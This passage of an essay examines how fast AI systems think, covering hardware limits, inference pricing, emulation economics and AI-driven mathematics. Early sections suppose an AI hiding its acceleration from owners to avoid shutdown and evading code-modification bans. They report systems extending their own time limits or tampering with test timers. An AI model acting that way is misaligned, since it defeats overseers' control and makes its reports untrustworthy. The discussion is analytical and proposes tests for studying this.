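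An AI may even be better off with less thinking. Bostrom notes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An AI that only had to keep a room at the right temperature might likewise be willing to run slowly, as long as it could call on a faster system in an emergency.

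Speeding up can also attract attention. If an AI suddenly used a thousand times as much computing power, its owners would probably notice the bill. Suppose an AI with a plan its owners would oppose has a 60% chance of success at its current speed. At a higher speed it has a 90% chance if nobody notices the change, but a 40% chance that somebody notices and shuts it down. Its overall chance at the higher speed is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, so it would do better to stay at its current speed. This objection is weaker for Bostrom's other route, in which the AI finds more efficient algorithms for the hardware it already has. An AI that finished the same work sooner and then sat idle might not use any more electricity. It could also suggest the improvement openly, since its owners might want it too.

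Companies control the speed of their AI systems for now, but Omohundro thinks an intelligent system would treat such limits as problems to solve. If its designers stopped it from changing its own code, it might build other agents to do the forbidden work, or create an extra layer of software on top of itself and change that instead. These methods could improve how it thinks, but running a program through an extra layer usually slows it down. Agents on other computers could do more to increase its speed, though the AI would need access to those computers and a way to pay for them.

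A current language model usually can't change how quickly its hardware produces tokens, but it may be able to finish a task sooner by using fewer tokens, writing a program to do slow calculations, or giving parts of the task to other models. An AI that wanted faster results would probably start with these methods, and its behavior would be hard to distinguish from that of an AI that was just good at its job.

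### More time or more speed

Some AI systems have already interfered with time limits, which could look like early evidence that they want to run faster. In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI described its AI Scientist, a system that used language models to do machine-learning research. When its code was too slow to finish within the time limit, the system extended the limit.

Sakana's system gave itself more time, which is different from seeking acceleration. An AI that thinks k times as fast gets kD hours of thinking in D hours, and the system increased D without changing k. It could have made its code faster, since it was writing the code, but extending the deadline was easier. An AI that did this in a contest with a rival would gain nothing, because it can't change when the rival finishes.

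In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, found that some models asked to make a program run faster had altered the way the test measured time. This made the program appear faster than it was, but it did not give the models more time to think or make them think faster.

Both cases give some support to Omohundro's claim that a capable system will try to get around barriers. They suggest that AI systems will sometimes interfere with a clock when this helps them complete a task or get a better score, so developers have reason to keep time limits and timers where the systems can't edit them. But this interference is not evidence that the systems want to think faster.

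A better test would let a model choose between twice the speed and twice the time limit on a task where both allow the same amount of thinking. If it had no preference, it would seem to care only about having enough thinking to do the task. Researchers could then add a rival who might finish first. If the model began choosing speed, it would be seeking speed for instrumental reasons. If it gave something up for speed even when speed couldn't improve the result, it might value speed for itself, or training might have given it a habit of picking the faster option.

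Asking a model whether it would like to run faster would be less informative than testing whether it would give anything up for speed. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that find people unbearably slow, so a model could say it wants speed even if it would not make that trade.

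## How fast AI systems can think and what speed costs

An AI's thinking speed is limited by its hardware and by how much someone will pay for it. Estimates range from roughly human speed to a million times faster, partly because the people making them have different machines in mind.

### From transistors to thoughts

Yudkowsky and Soares base their figure of 10,000 on the assumption that a neuron fires a hundred times a second and that imitating each firing takes a thousand transistor operations in a row. One LessWrong reader objected that imitating a neuron takes far more operations, perhaps billions. A defender of the estimate replied that most of those operations can happen at the same time, so only the steps that must follow one another affect the speed. Multiplying two numbers takes about eight ticks of a processor's clock, so a thousand ticks leave room for more than a hundred multiplications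 in a row.

Another reader compared an H100, a widely used AI chip, with 7,000 neurons, each connected to all the others, and calculated that the chip would be only ten times faster. This calculation overstates the arithmetic needed to update the neurons once by a factor of 7,000. It treats their activity as a multiplication of two 7,000-by-7,000 grids of numbers, which takes the chip about a millisecond, while the neurons need about ten. An update only requires multiplying one grid by a single list of 7,000 firing rates. The chip could do that arithmetic in about a ten-millionth of a second, but it would spend far longer fetching the 49 million connection strengths from memory.

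Brains largely avoid this problem, because each synapse both stores its strength and applies it. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil explains how much fetching and other delays slow AI. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI models tick about a billion times a second, but on one called the A100, even the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks to reach, and the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With other delays, any matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes at least about 4.5 microseconds on this chip. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A large model needs roughly 200 of these in a row for each token, so it produces a token every 20 milliseconds, or about 50 a second.

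That estimate depends heavily on using the chip efficiently. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second. So Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second was closer to the limit of what companies could afford to offer than of what their chips could do.

Erdil concluded that AI models didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He estimated that a brain does the equivalent of a million billion calculations a second, enough to run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. The comparison is fair as a measure of capacity, but a brain can't use that capacity to write a thousand words a second.

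His delays do count against the figure of 10,000 for an emulation on ordinary chips. Even if simulating a hundredth of a second of brain activity took only one matrix multiplication, an A100 would need 4.5 microseconds for it, which limits the speedup to about 2,200. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that their figure would hold even for an AI limited to modern hardware. Their defenders take "modern hardware" to mean modern transistors, which engineers could arrange in a machine designed for the job. Such a machine may well be able to reach 10,000, but nobody has designed one.

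In a reply to Erdil, an engineer who works on AI chips sketched a design in which every connection in the network has its own multiplying circuit, so that none has to wait. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 has, and he thought it could run one to two million times as fast as a brain. Erdil answered that a machine with a million billion such circuits, which is closer to the scale of a brain, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over three microseconds to cross a kilometre, so the whole machine could synchronise only about 300,000 times a second, or 300 times the engineer's figure for the brain. The engineer proposed splitting it into some 10,000 chips linked by optical cables, with each cluster of chips handling one layer. This would keep all the circuits busy, but a single thought would still have to pass through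 the layers in order.

### Why a language model is slow for one user

A large language model has too many weights to fit in the small, fast memory beside a GPU's arithmetic circuits. The chip therefore has to fetch them again for every token, and this sets a minimum time:

least time per token ≈ bytes of active weights / memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the hardware can read per second. A model's active weights are those it uses for a given token, which may be a small share of the total. If a model has 100 gigabytes of active weights, and eight chips can each read 8 terabytes a second, reading the weights for each token takes 100 / 64,000 of a second, or about 1.6 milliseconds. This limits the model to about 640 tokens a second, while a person reads about five.

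The formula explains why developers store weights in fewer bits. Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, has a trillion weights. Cerebras, a chip company that runs the model, says it uses 32 billion of them for each token. At four bits each, those 32 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes, so the same eight chips could in principle produce 4,000 tokens a second. In practice they will be much slower, because they also have to exchange results between layers and read the user's earlier text.

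Sharing hardware among users slows each user's output further, but it lowers the cost per token. A chip can use each weight it fetches for many users before fetching the next one. For example, a server might cost $72 an hour, or two cents a second. If it serves 100 people at 60 tokens a second each, it produces 6,000 tokens a second at $3.33 per million. If it serves five people at 500 tokens a second each, it produces 2,500 a second at $8 per million. *Speed was a niche, now it's strategic* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, also says that data centres cut the cost of a token by putting more users on the same hardware.

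Speculative decoding is one way around the limit. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single reading of its weights. If three guesses are right, the large model has produced at least three tokens in about the time it normally needs for one. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta's Llama 4 Maverick* reports that eight Blackwell GPUs passed 1,000 tokens a second for one user with this and other software changes. The changes made the same hardware four times faster.

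### How much thought is in a token?

Tokens are easy to count but are a poor measure of thought. A person typing quickly writes about one word a second, but may have spent a week working out what to write. Much of what a brain does never becomes words. Forecasters have estimated that humans think at about ten tokens a second, and using that figure instead of reading speed would halve the estimated speedup of AI over human thought.

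Models also use very different amounts of computation per token. Kimi K2.6 uses four times as many weights for each token as Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights. And a model that reasons in long, repetitive notes hasn't thought more than one that reaches the same answer in fewer tokens.

Comparing times on a whole task is better. Suppose a programmer needs four hours for a job, and a model needs to generate 100,000 tokens and wait ten minutes for tests to run. At 50 tokens a second, the model takes about 43 minutes, so k is about 5.5. At 750 tokens a second, it takes about 12 minutes, so k is about 20. Generating tokens 15 times faster makes the whole job only about 3.5 times faster, because the tests still take ten minutes.

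### The fastest services of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a faster way to run GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable available model. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the model produces up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. The service runs on Cerebras chips, each made from an entire wafer of silicon, which puts far more memory next to the arithmetic circuits. Cerebras (2026) also runs Kimi K2.6, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured there at 981 tokens a second, 23 times the median for companies that offer the model.

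| Model and service | Tokens per second for one user | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | Calculated from OpenAI's figures |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | Artificial Analysis |
| Llama 4 Maverick on eight Blackwell GPUs | over 1,000 | Artificial Analysis |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas HC1 | over 17,000 | Taalas |

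The HC1, a chip from the startup Taalas, has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits, which largely removes the need to fetch them from memory. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) points out that the chip can run only that model. Its owner can adjust the model with small add-ons, but a new model needs a new chip. Llama 3.1 8B is also far weaker than the best models of 2026, so the HC1 is better evidence of what circuits can do than of how fast a capable AI can think. *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article, reports a simulation in which several such chips run DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion weights, at about 12,000 tokens a second, but nobody had built that version.

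The companies' reported speeds are also maximums. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't say how many requests reach 750 tokens a second, and that users also wait for the model to read their input and for outside tools to respond. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a cheaper service, Fast mode, which guarantees large customers a lower speed of more than 80 tokens a second from GPT-5.6 Sol.

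These speedups don't seem to reduce quality much when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs some Claude models up to 2.5 times faster without changing the models or their abilities, though it doesn't shorten the wait for the first token. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) also claims no loss of quality. Both claims come from sellers, but they are plausible because giving a user a larger share of the hardware doesn't change the calculation. Artificial Analysis also found that storing Llama 4 Maverick's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 left its accuracy about the same on four benchmarks.

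Quality can suffer in less obvious ways. Activant Capital reported in June 2026 that about half the requests from coding agents contained more text than Cerebras's service could accept. The HC1 stores each weight in only three or six bits, and a reviewer on the developer site BestHub thought this made its answers worse. The other traditional way to gain speed is to use a smaller model. SiliconANGLE reported in August 2025 that Cerebras could run a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model at over 3,000 tokens a second, while Anthropic's much more expensive Claude 4 Opus ran at about 56.

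### Paying for speed

OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model in autumn 2026, at four prices. The first three prices below are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the last is from its *Flagship models*. The speeds are from OpenAI's *Fast mode* and Harris (2026), *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*.

| Service | Speed compared with Standard | Price per million output tokens |
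|---|---|---|
| Batch or Flex | slower | $25 |
| Standard | 1 | $50 |
| Fast | up to 2.5 | $100 |
| Ultrafast | up to 8 | $300 |

Ultrafast costs six times as much per token as Standard and can produce tokens eight times as fast, so an hour of continuous output costs 48 times as much. Over this range, the hourly cost rises almost with the square of the speed. If Standard produced 50 tokens a second, an hour of output would cost $9 on Standard and $432 on Ultrafast, which is about what an expensive lawyer charges. A government or a bank in a crisis would pay this without hesitation, though a student might hesitate.

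Prices also reflect competition and shortages, so they are only a rough guide to costs. In February 2026, Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost $150 per million output tokens, six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed (Willison, 2026). Fast mode for the newer Opus 5.5 costs $40. OpenAI charges three times its standard rate for Ultrafast on its GPT-6.2 models and plans to raise this to six times from March 2027. The HC1 has no speed premium, with an estimated cost of less than one cent per million tokens, but it runs a much weaker model.

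Better software also lowers the cost of speed. Harris, who works at NVIDIA, reports that GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast runs on the company's ordinary Blackwell GPUs, and that OpenAI used its own models to help make this possible. This is a small version of the loop Yudkowsky described in 1996, in which AIs speed up the computers they run on, and it didn't require a new chip factory. Harris doesn't say how much of the gain came from the models' work.

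### How much faster could language models get?

In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern starts from a demonstration in which an LLM running on Cerebras's chips wrote a program in 1.5 seconds. He wouldn't be surprised if engineers could cut this to about ten milliseconds, 150 times faster.

He lists ten ways to save time, some of which reduce the work. Models could reason more tersely or do more of their reasoning without words, and a programming language designed for them would need fewer tokens. Developers could also compress a model so that it needs fewer steps, or run several short attempts at once and keep the best. They could run chips faster with extreme cooling, build the weights into the circuits, as Taalas later did, or compute with light.

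Gwern's figure is a guess about what all these methods could achieve together, and they may not combine well. A compressed model, for example, may have few unnecessary steps left to remove. Some of the methods shorten the task rather than speed up the model's thinking, though a rival would care only about when the program was ready. Gwern also doubts that anyone would need to write complicated programs in milliseconds.

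A LessWrong user asked whether present methods could produce a speed superintelligence, given that processor clocks have almost stopped getting faster. The user doubted that ordinary processors would exceed 50 billion cycles a second even by 2062. Another user pointed out that the brain recognises an object in under 300 milliseconds, using parts far slower than transistors, because the signal passes through only about ten synapses. Artificial networks usually have many more layers, so designers might gain speed by making them wider and shallower. This user also predicted that early human-level AI could reach hundreds or thousands of passes through the network each second, a range the fastest services of 2026 have already reached.

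### Faster, better or more copies

Anyone with a fixed amount of hardware can use it to run a model faster, a larger model or more copies. Larger models are usually slower, which is one reason GPT-4 generated tokens more slowly than GPT-3.5. Gwern adds that speed can make up for a lack of intelligence in control problems, where even a crude robot hand can do impressive things if its controller reacts within milliseconds.

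Running several copies of a model is often better value than running one copy faster. For $300, a customer can get a million tokens from GPT-6 Astra on Ultrafast or six million on Standard. Suppose an attempt at a problem takes a million tokens and succeeds 40% of the time, and that a correct answer is easy to recognise. Six independent Standard attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct answer, compared with 40% for one Ultrafast attempt. The Ultrafast answer arrives up to eight times sooner, but that is worth the extra money only if there is a deadline or later steps depend on the answer. Real attempts tend to share mistakes, so the advantage of copies would be smaller than this calculation suggests.

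In a LessWrong debate over whether AI would make wars and other large events come faster, one participant argued that how often a society makes good decisions matters more than how fast its members think. If people in some society thought a hundred times as fast as we do, but each made only one decision a century, we would expect them to have fewer wars than we do.

Thinking speed has no effect on the world until somebody acts, as the example illustrates. But the example assumes that faster thinking doesn't lead to faster decisions, when a person who thinks a hundred times as fast would normally decide sooner as well. If N copies each produce v tokens a second, and a decision takes L tokens, together they make Nv/L decisions a second. If L is 50,000, a thousand copies at 50 tokens a second make one decision a second, and so does a single copy at 50,000 tokens a second. But each of the thousand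 copies takes nearly 17 minutes to decide, while the fast copy takes one second. That delay would matter to someone defending a network under attack, but not to someone who needs to approve a thousand loans.

The same participant pointed out that the number of decisions and the rate of economic growth have both risen over history without war becoming much more frequent. The opponent replied that there have been too few wars to tell, and that the rate of large strategic decisions has probably changed only by a factor of a few, which gives little evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase.

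They also disagreed about what customers would want. The sceptic expected people to choose quality over speed for the most important work, and guessed that AI doing such work would end up running at about 10 to 100 times human speed. The opponent expected strong demand for models much faster than people, and thought that an economy doubling every few weeks would need them.

So far, the sceptic's prediction looks better for ordinary use. Standard speeds have barely moved in several years. Erdil's estimate was 50 tokens a second, Claude 4 Opus ran at about 56 in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 runs at 68 (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*). Chips improved a great deal, but developers seem to have used most of the improvement for better models and lower prices. Ultrafast shows that there is also demand for speed, and customers no longer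 have to accept a weaker model to get it.

Users mostly seem to want faster output when a person is waiting. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recommends the faster setting for live debugging and the standard one for long tasks that the model does alone. An AI working without people would therefore have less use for today's premium speeds than its users do, unless it had a rival or a deadline.

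### The price of a fast emulation

Emulated people would face a similar choice. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about a society of emulations, how fast they run depends on their work. Grace (2015) explains the economics in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. An emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but about the same amount of memory to store its brain.

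If memory costs M an hour and computing at human speed costs C an hour, an emulation running at k times human speed costs M + Ck per hour of clock time, or M/k + C per subjective hour. If M is $1 and C is $10, a subjective hour costs $11 at human speed and just over $10 at k = 100, so in this model running faster than a human makes each subjective hour slightly cheaper. At k = 0.01, a subjective hour costs $110. Slowing down still lowers the cost per clock hour, but by very little once memory is the main expense.

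Hanson used this to estimate the speed of the slowest emulations, at which memory and computing cost about the same. At 2015 prices, his middle estimate was a ten-billionth of human speed. Grace points out that an emulation running that slowly since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

Managers might run faster than their workers. Hanson gave the example of a firm whose 256 workers and 64 line managers run at human speed, while its chief executive runs at 21 times that speed. Each clock hour, the executive would have about 20 subjective minutes to think about each line manager. A LessWrong reader asked why the firm wouldn't instead use 16 workers, four managers and an executive, all running at 16 times human speed. These 21 minds could do the same work with almost the same computing and about a fifteenth of the memory.

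Hanson estimates that storing a mind costs so much less than running it at human speed that the memory saving hardly matters. A firm might prefer 256 slow workers if it needed that many different skills, for example to translate a book into 256 languages. It might also find that the price of computing rises faster than speed. The simple model assumes that doubling the speed doubles the cost, but Ultrafast customers pay much more than that. It also bases the price of memory on capacity, though a fast mind would need fast memory, which is far more expensive.

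### Heat, size and slow computing

A brain uses about 20 watts. If a machine needed the same energy for each step of thought, a mind at k = 10,000 would use 200 kilowatts and one at k = 1,000,000 would use 20 megawatts. Today's chips are much less efficient. Erdil treats an H100, which draws 700 watts, as performing roughly as many calculations per second as a brain. At that efficiency, the two minds would need 7 megawatts and 700 megawatts, and the faster one would use most of the output of a large power station.

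Heat is harder to remove from a very fast mind because the machine must also be small. Signal delay limits a brain-like machine at k = 1,000,000 to about 60 centimetres across. Even at the brain's efficiency, a ball of that size would have to give off 20 megawatts. That is about 18 megawatts per square metre, more than a quarter of the Sun's output per square metre of surface. Water pumped through the machine could carry the heat away, but this would take nearly 100 litres a second, with the water warming by 50 degrees. At k = 10,000, the machine could be 60 metres across and would produce a hundredth of the heat. A mind that needed fewer connections than a brain could be smaller and cooler, but it might also be less capable.

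Running slowly could save a lot of energy. An ordinary computer constantly erases information, and physics requires each erased bit to release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A reversible computer would avoid most of this heat by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. It would still lose some energy to friction-like effects, but this loss falls as the machine slows down, so at half the speed each step would lose about half as much.

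The best speed would then depend on the prices of hardware and energy. If the machine does s steps an hour, each step costs h/s for hardware plus e·s for energy, where h is the hourly cost of the hardware and e depends on the energy price. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, at s = √(h/e). If hardware became 100 times cheaper and energy stayed the same price, the best speed would fall to a tenth. Nobody has built a large reversible computer. If someone did, an AI with an enormous amount of thinking to do and no rival could do more of it by running many slow minds than a few fast ones.

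### The range of possible speeds

Comparing language models with a person who reads five tokens a second gives a rough estimate of their speedup, but it measures output more than thought. The speedup ranges for a brain-like mind are even less certain, because nobody has emulated a human brain at any speed.

| | Language models | Brain-like minds |
|---|---|---|
| Measured by 2026 | About 10 to 200 times reading speed for large models, and over 3,000 times for one small model | Nothing yet |
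| What engineering may permit | About 2,000 times reading speed for a large model, if hardwired chips work as simulated | From hundreds up to perhaps 10,000 times human speed, on purpose-built hardware |
| What physics may permit | Higher, but with no well-supported figure | Perhaps 1,000,000 times human speed, if designers can remove the heat |

The figure of a million assumes a machine about as efficient as the brain, with signals that travel at nearly the speed of light and circuits that add almost no delay.

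## What faster thinking has gained in research and in contests

Faster thinking should be especially valuable in mathematics, where nobody has to wait for cells to divide or a factory to open. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems. An unreleased AI model from the company wrote most of the material and, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), solved the problems within weeks.

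### Hundreds of theorems at once

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. An average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid OpenAI service. The paper very roughly prices that computing at $100 to $1,000. Nearly every result came from a single agent responding to a single prompt (The Indian Express, *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*).

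The three-hour figure measures computing, and the clock time may have been different. If the model did spend three hours on each of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it, one copy would need 12,000 hours, or about 16 months, to work through them all. But the problems were mostly separate, so many copies could work on them at once. Speed therefore explains why a result took hours when a mathematician might have needed months, while the hundreds of results came from running many copies.

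The model solved about 9% of the problems, and OpenAI hasn't said which ones it failed to solve. It might have solved some of those with more time to think. The most striking result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the spacing of the prime numbers. OpenAI says this result didn't come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours. A month earlier, the same model had tackled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using a large swarm of agents. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the solution took 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took 17.

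Checking the results has been slower. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* says that checking proofs written in ordinary language is extremely labour-intensive. Proofs can instead be translated into Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Hindustan Times counted Lean proofs for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%, while Leech and colleagues give 42%, perhaps because OpenAI kept adding them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, a sign error had ruined an argument in one, and the other two relied on that argument. OpenAI also repaired 14 other manuscripts.

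Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the code states the right theorem. This check matters, and according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had done it for the release as of 10 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

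Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If he is right, then even with a few papers withdrawn, a model can now do a large amount of original mathematics in a few weeks, though the exact amount is still uncertain.

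It is also unclear how useful the results are. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of them. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to adopt it soon. By its formula, the improvement for a trillion data points is less than a billionth. He has no doubt that some practical uses would follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas. The alternative he mentions is leaving AI to understand and apply them. So an AI that wanted power could prove many theorems quickly without getting any closer to it.

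### From eleven days to twenty-nine hours

Checking a mathematical proof may soon be as fast as producing one. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages, and mathematicians expected a full translation into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents running one of its models completed the translation in 11 days in the summer of 2026. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant for the same task. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

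Five years is about 166 times as long as 11 days, but that ratio isn't the agents' speedup factor, because dozens of them worked around the clock, while a mathematician with a grant must also make time for sleep and teaching.

In November, 1,000 agents repeated the work in 28.7 hours with no researcher directing them, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026). That is about nine times faster than the first run, but the token counts suggest that no agent had to think nine times faster. The first team produced about 6 billion tokens in 264 hours, or 23 million an hour. The later team produced about 2 billion in 28.7 hours, or 70 million an hour. It used a third as many tokens and produced them three times as fast. Per agent, 70 million tokens an hour is only about 19 a second, well below the standard speed of current services, presumably because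 agents spent much of their time waiting for Lean or for one another. The later team also had a newer model and 47 lemmas, or intermediate results, from the first run.

More agents helped only up to a point. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), from the technology site iXBT, gives a timeline of the agents' work on Fermat's Last Theorem. After 27 minutes, they had proved three of their 60 statements, and the lead agent put off 47 that looked too hard. The agents proved the remaining ten in about 70 minutes. The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof depends. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at below 1%. Once little else remained, the lead agent assigned about 750 helpers to it. They split it into 2,418 subtasks, nested up to ten levels deep, and finished it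 28.4 hours after the start. Lean confirmed the whole theorem 18 minutes later.

The helpers could work on many of those subtasks at the same time, because an agent can use a lemma before anyone has proved it. But someone has to decide how to divide a problem before anyone can work on the pieces, so ten levels of division may require ten decisions in a row. Adding a thousand helpers would not speed up that sequence, but faster agents would finish it sooner.

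Large teams also have problems that a single fast mind would avoid. In the earlier project, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. When Anthropic's researchers ran 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

Lean proofs of other difficult results soon followed. In 2013 Harald Helfgott had claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, in an argument that eventually filled more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that it had been formally verified by 10 November 2026. The startup Axiom Math formalised a classification theorem whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages, and said it had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while doing so.

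Computers run these checks, so the checks can speed up along with the thinking, but human understanding doesn't. In October, OpenAI said its model had made progress on the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof and want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Reading it at ten pages a day would take almost four months.

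### When more thinking stops helping

Faster thinking is useful only if the extra thinking improves the answer. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, tested this by making a language model think for longer. Whenever the model was about to stop, they added the word "Wait" to its reasoning, which often led it to check its work. Its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%. After about six additions, the gains levelled off and the model tended to repeat itself.

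More thinking can even make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) gave models several kinds of problem, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant numbers. Some models made more mistakes the longer they reasoned, partly because they began to use the irrelevant details. Both experiments used models that are now old. The Navier–Stokes result suggests that newer models can use far more thinking time before they get stuck, so the limit is probably higher now, but nobody has shown that it is gone.

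Where accuracy does keep rising, it often rises by a similar amount each time the thinking time doubles. A speedup of k = 1,000 allows about ten doublings before the same deadline. Adding 1 hour of thought to the first hour then helps about as much as adding 500 hours to the first 500. An AI at k = 10 would therefore have about a third of the benefit of one at k = 1,000.

### Slow hands and unfinished software

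The gains look smaller in laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biology tasks to do by hand. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the AI models of mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

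The AI could answer a question in seconds, but the beginner still had to do the lab work. This loosely fits Kelly's view that thinking can't replace experiments. But the models are more than a year out of date, and the trial tested whether AI advice helps beginners, not whether faster advice helps experts. A biologist already skilled at lab work might gain much more from a better plan.

Software should be an easier case, since a program can be finished without leaving the computer, but companies still need people to decide what to build and to review and release the software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match.

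By Amdahl's law, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases came only 1.3 times as fast, coding was roughly 36% of the work of producing a release. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise the rate of releases by only about 56%. This calculation treats coding activity as a measure of speed, which may overstate how much faster coding became. Programmers may have used AI to write longer programs or to start projects they later abandoned, which would increase activity without bringing any release closer.

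He and colleagues (2026) found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. That is a large increase, but someone still has to decide whether to accept each request, and programmers can split the same work into more requests.

Anthropic has better access to its models than any customer, yet it found no sustained doubling of its research pace in its September 2026 system card. This counts against the idea that cheap, fast coding leads directly to fast research.

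All of these studies measured people using AI, so they provide little evidence about an AI working alone. If slow human reviewers cause most of the delay, an AI that reviewed its own code could avoid that delay, though it might also release more mistakes. Most of the programmers also presumably used AI at ordinary speeds. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to give two groups the same model, run it ten times as fast for one of them, and compare how much each group finished.

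### The slow corporation

Without such an experiment, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the value of speed by imagining companies that lack it. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, they compare companies with the same total computing power but very different amounts of time to use it.

| Company | Time for research | H100 chips | Total computing |
|---|---|---|---|
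| SlowCorp | 1 week | 500 million | about 10 million chip-years |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 10 million | 10 million chip-years |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp is an imaginary company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. They get 50 subjective years of work out of one clock year, but the company's ten million chips seem 50 times slower to them, as if they had only 200,000. AutomatedCorp also has far more researchers than NormalCorp, while SlowCorp has fewer. If you think SlowCorp would achieve much less in its week than NormalCorp in its year, you should expect AutomatedCorp to achieve much more than NormalCorp. If you think SlowCorp would do almost as well, because computing power is what matters, you should expect automation to add little.

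Most people would probably say SlowCorp would do badly. Even with half a billion chips, its staff could study the result of one experiment and plan the next only a few times before the week was over.

One reader objected that this comparison is unfair to SlowCorp, because training a model ten times as fast usually takes more than ten times the chips. The reader suggested giving every company 50 years and 200,000 chips, but having the slower companies' staff work for only a small part of each year, so that their chips could finish long training runs while the staff were away. The reader thought this SlowCorp would get a lot more done than the original one, though still much less than AutomatedCorp. This test seems fairer because it changes the researchers' time without changing the chips they have.

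Another objection is that SlowCorp would struggle partly because today's methods suit today's mix of staff and chips. Moving away from that mix in either direction hurts a company, so AutomatedCorp might struggle too. But AutomatedCorp would have 50 subjective years to work out better methods.

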